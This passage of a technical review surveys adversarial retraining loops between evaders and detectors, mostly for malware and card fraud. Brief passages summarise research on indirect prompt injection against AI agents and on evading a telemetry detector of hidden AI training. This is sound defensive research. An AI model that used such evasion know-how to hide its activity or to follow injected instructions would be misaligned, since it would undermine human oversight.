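Detectors 1 and 2 stopped attack 1 almost completely, but detector 3 missed 85.4% of it. Attack 2 failed against detectors 2 and 3 and then worked again on detectors 4 and 5. An evader that kept its old attacks could therefore have sent more than half of its traffic past each of the last three detectors.

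A plot of the newest attack against the newest detector would hide this. It would show only the miss rates for those pairings, which were 95.0%, 90.2%, 59.7%, 8.9% and 32.9%. Detector 3 missed 8.9% of attack 4 but 85.4% of attack 1, even though attack 4 was aimed directly at it. The low figure therefore reflects a weak attacker. The search took one step of fixed size for each connection, which can easily miss a better evasion.

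Under the first rule, the detectors did even worse. From detector 2 onwards, they missed at least 99.8% of the original malware, and every new attack got at least 91% of its traffic through. This resembles the flipping in Balcan and colleagues' model, where the operator also trains only on the latest evasions.

When Novo and Morla kept all earlier data for retraining, no detector missed more than 0.2% of any attack it had trained on, as the theory of accumulated data suggests. New attacks also became less effective, with success rates of 95.0%, 99.5%, 14.3%, 0.5% and 3.0%. However, Novo and Morla never attacked the last detector directly, and the one-step search may have failed here too.

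The simulated evader also had more freedom than a real one, since it could alter all 86 features. In a separate test, it could alter only one feature, and the changes were applied to recorded traffic. The original detector then missed 26.1% of malicious connections, compared with 95.0% when the evader could alter all 86.

### When new evasions run out

More recent experiments usually retrain the detector on old evasions as well as new ones. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) did this with three families of Windows malware in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. Their detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The attacker was MAB-malware, a program that learns which changes from a fixed list get a file past the detector. In each round, they attacked the current detector and retrained it on all the evasions found so far. They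 stopped when the attacker found no new evasions, after three to five rounds. The table shows the percentage of test malware that evaded each detector.

| Malware family | No retraining | One retraining | Repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Strab | 77.36 | 45.28 | 1.89 |
| DCRat | 96.00 | 90.00 | 0 |

The number of new evasions fell unevenly. For DCRat, the attacker found 155 in each of three rounds and then none, so anyone who stopped a round early would have concluded that retraining was useless. For Strab, the counts were 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1, so the drop in the third round was a false sign of convergence.

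The study is small, with 500 samples per family, half of them benign. The percentages are consistent with about 50 malicious test files per family, so 1.89% would be a single file. A detector with a true evasion rate of almost 6% would still stop all 50 files about one time in twenty. Repeated retraining also used more data than a single retraining (465 evasions instead of 155 for DCRat), so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training against an attacker that adapts from the benefit of a larger training set.

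Jurečková and colleagues conclude from stable evasion rates that the loop reached an approximate Nash equilibrium, and they argue that the detector had exhausted the attacker's search. But an equilibrium requires that no permitted strategy does better, and they tested only one search program. Its failure is good evidence about that program but much weaker evidence about other ways of searching the same list.

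How soon evasions run out also depends on how long the attacker searches. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, hardened seven Android malware detectors over 15 rounds. In each round they trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning, added all its distinct evasions to the training data and retrained the detector. With a fixed amount of attacker training per round, the number of new evasions collapsed after five rounds. When they doubled that amount every five rounds, the attacker found new evasions in all 15.

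A loop that stops at the first round without new evasions may therefore stop too early. Jurečková and colleagues' loops ended after about as many rounds as REPLICANT's fixed-budget attacker took to stop finding evasions. The detectors and attackers differed, so this doesn't prove that more evasions existed for the Windows malware, but a longer search would have been an easy way to check.

### A fixed menu of changes

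Even a thorough search covers only the changes that the experiment permits. McFadden and colleagues tested this by hardening detectors against an attacker who could use half of the available changes. When the final attacker had the same half, 8.7% of its malware evaded detection. The researchers then added the remaining changes in steps, and with the full set 91.3% evaded detection. The hardened detectors had learned to resist a particular set of changes, and attack and retraining would have had to start again when that set grew.

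*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) defines robustness relative to a given set of changes an attacker can make. A detector is *p*-robust for that set if the best possible attacker using only those changes fails with probability *p*. The paper applied repeated retraining to a model used in a commercial antivirus product and reduced the attacker's success to 0% after a few rounds. This result covers only the set of changes the paper defines. The paper argues that designers should train on all the changes real attackers can make and no others.

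Retraining a detector on simulated evasions can give a false sense of progress. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retrained Android malware detectors either on modified apps or on altered feature values with no working app behind them. Retraining on altered values gave little or no protection against the modified apps, and the gap between the two methods reached 96%. The loops stopped after a fixed number of rounds or when no new samples appeared, so a loop using altered values could run out of evasions while modified apps still evaded the detector. Retraining on one kind of modified app sometimes protected against other kinds.

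Some features are hard for any evader to change. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector that uses readings such as power and temperature to tell whether a graphics processor is training an AI model. Training includes a backward pass through the model, which takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, and an evader can't easily avoid using the energy this requires. Over five rounds, they designed new evasions that targeted the detector's weaknesses and retrained it on them, ending with 20 families. They also gave the detector features tied to physical limits, such as total energy use.

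To test the detector on unfamiliar evasions, the researchers retrained it on all but one family and then tested it on the one left out. Mean accuracy was 95.2% for families designed without inspecting the classifier, and 92.2% when families that exploited its known weaknesses were included. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%, and accuracy on the hardest disguised workloads ranged from 43% to 87%. Evaders would choose among those hardest cases, so the average overstates how well the detector would perform against them. This test is still better than retesting on familiar evasions, but nobody designed the omitted family to evade the retrained detector.

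### Fresh attackers

A stricter test is to freeze the final detector and train a new attacker against it. *How to Train your Antivirus* explains that evasions produced during the loop come from the same attacker the detector learned to stop, so the detector's success against them doesn't measure its robustness. The paper recommends training the new attacker from scratch on items held back from the loop. A better attacker might succeed where this one fails, so its success rate is only a lower limit on what evaders could achieve.

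REPLICANT shows how misleading results against the original attacker can be. McFadden and colleagues also hardened the seven detectors for 15 rounds with APG, an older attack that chooses changes greedily for one item at a time. The table gives each attacker's average evasion rate with full access to the hardened detectors.

| Detectors hardened with | Evasion by APG | Evasion by REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
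| APG | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The random forest is the clearest case. After hardening with APG, it missed 7.8% of APG's evasions but 77.4% of REPLICANT's. A researcher who tested it only with APG would have called it robust. McFadden and colleagues argue that hardening with REPLICANT worked better because a learning attacker tries many different combinations of changes, while APG mostly repeats a few.

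In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) ran a fresh-attacker test on detectors of state-backed influence campaigns. They built simulated accounts from the posting behaviour of real Twitter campaigns. Each account chose the emotion, type and timing of its posts, and after each post the detector flagged the account, cleared it or kept monitoring it. They trained the accounts and detectors in turn, sometimes training each on stored material from earlier rounds, a method similar to the history buffers in GAN training.

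Tian and Rizoiu repeated this in ten versions of the game, in which the accounts had different starting points and goals. In their full method, they then trained a single detector on the accounts from all ten, in order from easiest to hardest to detect. For the final test, they froze this detector and three others and trained new accounts against each from three starting points. The table shows the share of accounts each detector missed from the worst of those three starting points.

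| Detector trained on | Accounts from the original experiment | Fresh accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| One kind of adapting account | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| All ten kinds, random order | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| All ten kinds, easiest first | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Fresh accounts did better against every detector, but the full method lost the least. The detector trained on one kind of adapting account had specialised. It missed 31% of fresh accounts that started like its training opponents and 64% of those that started from unaltered campaign behaviour. Variety among the opponents therefore seems to matter here too, as does their order.

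The fresh accounts had only 100 rounds of training and the same choices of emotion, type and timing as before. Even within those limits, the final miss rates may be too low. Against the detector trained in random order, accounts from two starting points had miss rates above 0.5 on validation data during training, but ended at 0.37 and 0.34 on the test data.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested the detectors on archived campaigns by actors absent from the training data. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious accounts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The full method scored 0.81, compared with 0.62 for training only on archived campaigns. The gain from simulated opponents extended to real accounts, but those accounts weren't reacting to either detector.

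### How researchers judge convergence

These experiments differ in what they count as convergence, as well as in length and in what the evader may do.

| Experiment | Rounds | What the evader may change | Old evasions in training | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | 1 | traffic features, in up to five small steps | one batch only | same kind of attack again |
| Novo and Morla | 5 | any feature, by a limited amount | three rules compared | every attack against every detector |
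| Jurečková and colleagues | 3 to 5 | files, from a fixed list of changes | all kept | no new evasions |
| McFadden and colleagues | 15 | apps, from a fixed list of code additions | all kept | two attackers and a longer list |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 5 | how a training job runs | all kept | one evasion family left out |
| Tian and Rizoiu | until results level off | emotion, type and timing of posts | random draws from the record | fresh attackers |

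Tian and Rizoiu stopped each game when average results barely changed between two successive training periods, or when the game reached a maximum length. A steady cycle can also meet the first condition, because averages over full cycles stay constant while both sides keep switching strategies. Tian and Rizoiu tested the final accounts from each game against the final detectors from all ten games, but finding cycles would require comparing successive versions of the accounts and detectors within one game.

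Freezing one side during training helps explain why an evasion rate falls. *CoDeL* (2026) does this for a defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. When both sides learned, the attacker's success rate fell from 0.294 to 0.032 over ten rounds. When the attacker used a fixed set of attacks, its success rate fell from 0.404 to 0.045 within three rounds, so the defender learned little in later rounds. When only the attacker learned, its success rate rose from 0.273 to 0.662.

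The rise shows that the attacker could learn, so the fall in the main experiment wasn't simply due to an attacker that never improved. But the attacker's strength depended on how the researchers rewarded it. Without one part of the reward, its success against the frozen defender levelled off near 0.510.

Rises and falls in a short record may also be due to chance. *Peer Pressure* (2026) set an attacker against a defender in a code-security task and divided the record into six periods. The attacker's evasion rates were 0.50, 0.25, 0.75, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.00, which could look like a cycle followed by a win for the defender. However, each period had only two to four relevant cases, and the paper concludes that an attacker with a constant success rate of 0.45 could produce the same range. Such an attacker would have a 9% to 30% chance of failing in every case in any one period. In *Whetstones*,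 Luo (2026) followed adaptive malware through four generations against a behavioural detector, but the result for the variant that finally survived is based on three runs.

### Retraining while the data drift

Most of these loops reuse the same malicious items in every round, but an operator also has to keep up with new malware and new legitimate software. McFadden and colleagues tested several ways of updating their detectors over three years of Android apps. Monthly updates used labels for the 400 apps the detector was least sure about. The table shows the average F1 score (0 to 100) and the evasion rate of an attacker with full access to the original detector.

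| Method | F1 on ordinary apps | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardening at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates that include new evasions | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates made the detector much better at catching new malware but did almost nothing against the attacker. Hardening had the opposite effect. When the hardened detectors received ordinary monthly updates, the old attacker's success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, although the attacker had not changed. Old attacks can therefore start to work again because new training data weaken what the detector had learned.

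The last method avoids most of this loss by running one round of attack on each month's malware and adding the evasions to the update. Its 0.6% evasion rate probably underestimates how often evaders who keep adapting would succeed, because the attackers in this test never learned from the updated detectors. In the earlier test, attackers with full access to the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time.

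## Measurements from deployed detectors

To apply the models to a real detector, an operator needs to know its label delay and retraining interval. Most of the measurements come from malware scanning and card fraud. Some describe detectors in daily use. In others, researchers test a detector on years of real malware, in date order, that appeared before the detector was built.

### How long malware labels take to settle

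Researchers often take malware labels from VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files with more than 70 antivirus scanners. The scanners' verdicts differ and change over time, so a file's label depends on when researchers look it up and how many matching verdicts they require.

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. The researchers counted an app as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it, and compared older and newer verdicts for the 370,000 apps that met this threshold. Among the malicious apps from 2013, 91% had gained detections. Fewer than 1% of all the malicious apps counted as benign under the newer verdicts, although the share was 5% for apps from 2017. The comparison excludes malware that fewer than four scanners initially flagged.

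Individual scanners can take a long time to settle on a verdict. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) had 65 scanners recheck 14,423 Windows programs, all new to VirusTotal, daily for over a year. By day 50, only 9% of the files had verdicts that no scanner later changed. More than half of the changes were brief flips that soon reversed.

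Requiring two detections instead of one to call a file malicious removes most of this noise. It cut the share of files that changed label during the year from about 42% to 3%. But a stable label can still be wrong, and Zhu and colleagues had no independent labels for these files. They also surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found that 104 took a single snapshot of its verdicts.

### What late labels cost a malware detector

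In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) measured how strongly detection depends on late labels, using 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. To get final labels, they had the scanners recheck doubtful files at least eight months after collection ended. Among files with several scans, 30% gained five or more detections between the first scan and the last, while 0.25% lost that many, so most errors in early labels are malware labeled as benign.

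A new detector was trained every week and tested on the following week's files. The table shows how much malware each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of benign files.

| Labels available for training | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| Scan results that existed at the time | 76% |
| Final labels after four weeks | 80% |
| Final labels after one week | 84% |
| Final labels at once | 92% |

Shortening the delay from four weeks to one added 4 percentage points, and removing the delay entirely added another 8. Miller and colleagues point out that the results in the middle rows are optimistic, because scanners may take much longer than four weeks to recognise some malware. The last row matches what researchers get when they label old training data with today's verdicts, so this common practice makes a detector look far better than it would have been in use.

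Expert review can recover most of the loss. With a stricter limit of 0.5% on false alarms, the detector caught 72% of malware using the labels available at the time and 91% using final labels. Adding 80 expert reviews a day, roughly one for every fifteen files in the sample, raised detection from 72% to 89%. Miller and colleagues simulated the reviewers by revealing the final label of each chosen file. When they made the simulated reviewers miss 10% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of benign files, detection fell to 82%.

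Reviews also helped with malware that no scanner recognised on its first submission. The sample contained 6,873 such files, and the reviewed detector caught 44% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Fast and slow fraud labels

Labels for card fraud come from two sources with very different delays. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system their industrial partner used. A classifier ranks transactions that have already gone through, and investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards. The cardholders' answers provide labels quickly, but for only about 100 cards a day. Labels for all other transactions depend on customers noticing and disputing a charge. If nobody disputes a transaction within a set period, such as a month, the system counts it as genuine.

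The study used more than 75 million online transactions from a three-year period, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that the slow labels were delayed by 7 or 15 days and did not measure how long customers took. They retrained every classifier daily except one, which they never updated. The table shows what share of the 100 cards checked each day had actually been used fraudulently, based on data from 2014 and 2015.

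| Labels used for training | 7-day delay | 15-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Initial data only, no updates | not reported | 23% |
| Slow labels | 25% | 24% |
| All labels at once (impossible in practice) | 30% | 31% |
| Investigators' labels | 32% | 36% |
| Investigators' and slow labels, in separate classifiers | 37% | 38% |

For classifiers trained only on slow labels, delay lowered the share of correct alerts by 5 to 7 percentage points. Daily retraining on labels that were 15 days old was only one point better than never retraining, though it was four points better in data from 2013. The two columns also differ in how many days of data each classifier used, so the longer delay doesn't always look worse.

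The investigators' few labels were more useful than immediate labels for every transaction, because they were concentrated on cases like those the system had to rank. But they were a poor guide to ordinary transactions. A classifier trained only on them ranked a random fraud above a random genuine transaction 87% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on immediate labels for every transaction. Theorems about delay treat all labels as equally informative, so they do not account for this difference.

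### Decay without updates

Haque and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table gives the results for the model that scored best at the start, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

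Detector scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. On an older collection, which ended in 2018, the same type of detector levelled off at an F1 of about 67.

Part of the late fall in F1 may come from the data collection. Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps a year but found only 794 malicious ones for 2024. A detector that misses 64.1% of malware and flags 1.3% of benign apps would have an F1 of 52 on 50,000 apps of each kind. With 794 malicious apps and 50,000 benign ones, its F1 would drop to 33 without any change in the malware or the detector, because false alarms would outnumber the malware it catches.

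*TESSERACT* (2018) sets out rules to prevent such distortions. Training apps must be older than test apps, malicious and benign apps must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware, estimated at about 10% for Android. The study applied these rules to three published detectors, using 129,000 apps from three years. The detectors trained on apps from 2014 had average F1 scores of 58, 32 and 64 over the next 24 months.

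For the first few months, the detector that scored 58 outperformed the one that scored 64, so the best choice can depend on how often the operator retrains. An operator who retrains every month or two needs a detector that performs well at first, but slow decay matters more when retraining is rare.

### Periodic retraining and active learning

In recent studies, updates consistently slow the decay in detectors' accuracy. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports 400 experiments with three retraining policies. Retraining only when a statistical test found a change in the data was far more accurate than never retraining, and slightly less accurate than retraining on a fixed schedule. This suggests that an operator can skip some updates with little loss of accuracy, at least in tests that replay recorded malware.

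Labels are often the more expensive part of retraining. In active learning, the operator chooses which new items experts should label, usually those the detector classifies with the least confidence. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) combines active learning with semi-supervised learning, which also trains on unlabelled items. On Android and Windows malware, the combination performed about as well as full retraining and cut labelling costs by up to 90%.

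Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that the F1 score of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 99 to 76 within six months. They then trained detectors on apps from 2012 and tested them on later apps, up to 2018. Each month they added labels for 200 new apps, retrained, and tested on the next month's apps. Without updates, the detectors missed 38% of malware on average. The best earlier active-learning method reduced this to 14%, and theirs reduced it to 9%.

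The method learns to place apps from the same malware family close together and all malware far from benign apps. It then selects apps that fit poorly with its training data for labeling. In one case, it selected samples from the family causing the most misses, which the earlier method did not, and so it recovered faster from a sudden rise in missed malware.

The experiment assumes that analysts always label the chosen apps correctly by the next update. The results of Miller and colleagues suggest that this assumption matters a great deal if the labels come from scanners. The detector's own labels are no substitute for the analysts' labels. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier system, DroidEvolver, trained on its own labels and was quickly corrupted by its errors.

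Keeping old data helps too. Haque and colleagues updated a neural network once a year and tested it on apps from every year, past and future. After the 2024 update, the average F1 was 88 if the network trained on all data so far and 83 if it trained only on the newest year. The 2025 data contained just 23 malicious apps, and after that update the average F1 was 89 with all the data and 73 with only the newest year. A single poor batch can therefore weaken a detector trained only on the newest data. But antivirus companies may be unable to keep everything, because they can receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day.

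Miller and colleagues varied the retraining interval with 80 reviews a day and found that the benefit of shorter intervals began to diminish at around two weeks. Operators update more often than that. The fraud system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe retrains its classifier every evening, when enough of the investigators' labels have come in. Zhu and colleagues report that VirusTotal's scanners also change daily.

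The detector that evaders face may change between retrainings of its classifier. Fraud investigators also write rules by hand to block new schemes, and withdraw rules that cause too many false alarms.

Updates don't guarantee steady performance. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that classifiers may still be inconsistent over time when researchers retrain them.

### Why decay doesn't measure reaction

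Some malware authors react to detectors. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier research that found they often submit drafts to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise them until no scanner flags them. But this doesn't show how much of the measured decay comes from such revisions.

A detector trained on old data also gets worse for reasons other than evasion. New versions of Android change what ordinary apps do, and developers adopt new tools. Cardholders spend more, and differently, during holidays. Criminals may switch to a new kind of fraud because it pays better, whether or not a detector was catching the old one.

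Replays can't separate the causes because every detector in a replay faces the same recorded malware. The people who wrote that malware were reacting, if at all, to the scanners and app stores of the time. The 38% miss rate of Chen and colleagues' static detector was therefore measured when nobody was trying to evade it. If it had been in use, evaders might have done much better against it, as the attackers in the REPLICANT experiments did. The gain from monthly updates might also have been smaller if evaders had responded to each one. In the terms of the earlier theorems, replays can measure regret but not policy regret.

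Missing labels hide the most successful evasions. Haque and colleagues counted an app as benign if no scanner flagged it, so the benign group includes any malware that fooled every scanner. They discarded apps with one to three detections, which probably include malware that fooled most scanners. The fraud system likewise treats an unreported fraud as a genuine transaction and trains on it. When a detector misses malware or fraud that was mislabeled this way, the miss counts as a correct answer.

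When labels depend on the detector, scammers can appear to react to an update even if they haven't. Suppose scammers use two tactics, A and B, send 1,000 items a week with each, and never change. The old detector flags 80% of A and 20% of B, and the new one does the reverse. If investigators label only flagged items, A falls from 80% of known scams to 20% on the day of the update. If the next update reverses the detector again, A seems to return, and the record looks like the four-move cycle even though only the detector changed.

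A real return of an old tactic need not be strategic either. Haque and colleagues' old detector partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, which means that it recognised malware from those years more easily than malware from 2018. Evaders could have gone back to old methods because newer detectors no longer recognised them. But the mix of malware families could also have changed for other reasons, and only ten families appeared in every year before 2025. Rises and falls in the share of fraud alerts that are correct may also have causes other than strategy. For every classifier that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues plotted, including the one they never updated, this share peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards.

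### How to separate reaction from drift

An operator could separate evaders' reactions to an update from changes that would have happened anyway by comparing what evaders send before and after an update whose timing did not depend on what they were doing. Many updates don't meet this condition. If the operator retrains because a new scam is getting through, the scam was already spreading and might have faded without the update. Fixing the date months ahead avoids this problem, unless evaders know the schedule or the date coincides with something else, such as a holiday. Choosing the date at random addresses both exceptions.

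Evaders who react to an update should do so soon after it, by changing the features that the new detector treats differently. For example, if the update makes an app permission more suspicious, they will stop requesting it. Drift unrelated to the update should continue at its previous pace. The operator could also deploy the new detector for only some customers and use the rest for comparison, provided that different evaders target the two groups.

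The measurement needs labels that don't depend on which detector is in use. A random sample of all items would provide them, but at a fraud rate of 0.2%, a sample of 10,000 transactions would contain only about 20 frauds. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues add that investigators would ignore requests to check transactions that don't look risky. Customer disputes depend less on the detector, but they arrive late and leave out frauds that nobody notices.

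Frequent updates make the comparison harder. If evaders take a week to respond and the detector changes daily, their response to one update overlaps with the next six. To measure how quickly evaders respond, the operator would have to keep one version in place for several weeks, as in the block method against evaders with memory, and accept more missed items in the meantime. The operator needs this number to calculate the evader's share of successes, *d*/(*d* + *e*), and can't get it from measurements of label delay and decay.

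The same approach could test for strategic cycling. Before each update, the operator would run the new detector on stored examples of old tactics and note which tactics it no longer catches. If evaders cycle strategically, those tactics should come back more often after the update than old tactics that the detector still catches. If both groups return equally often, seasonal patterns or changes in the mix of criminals would better explain their return.
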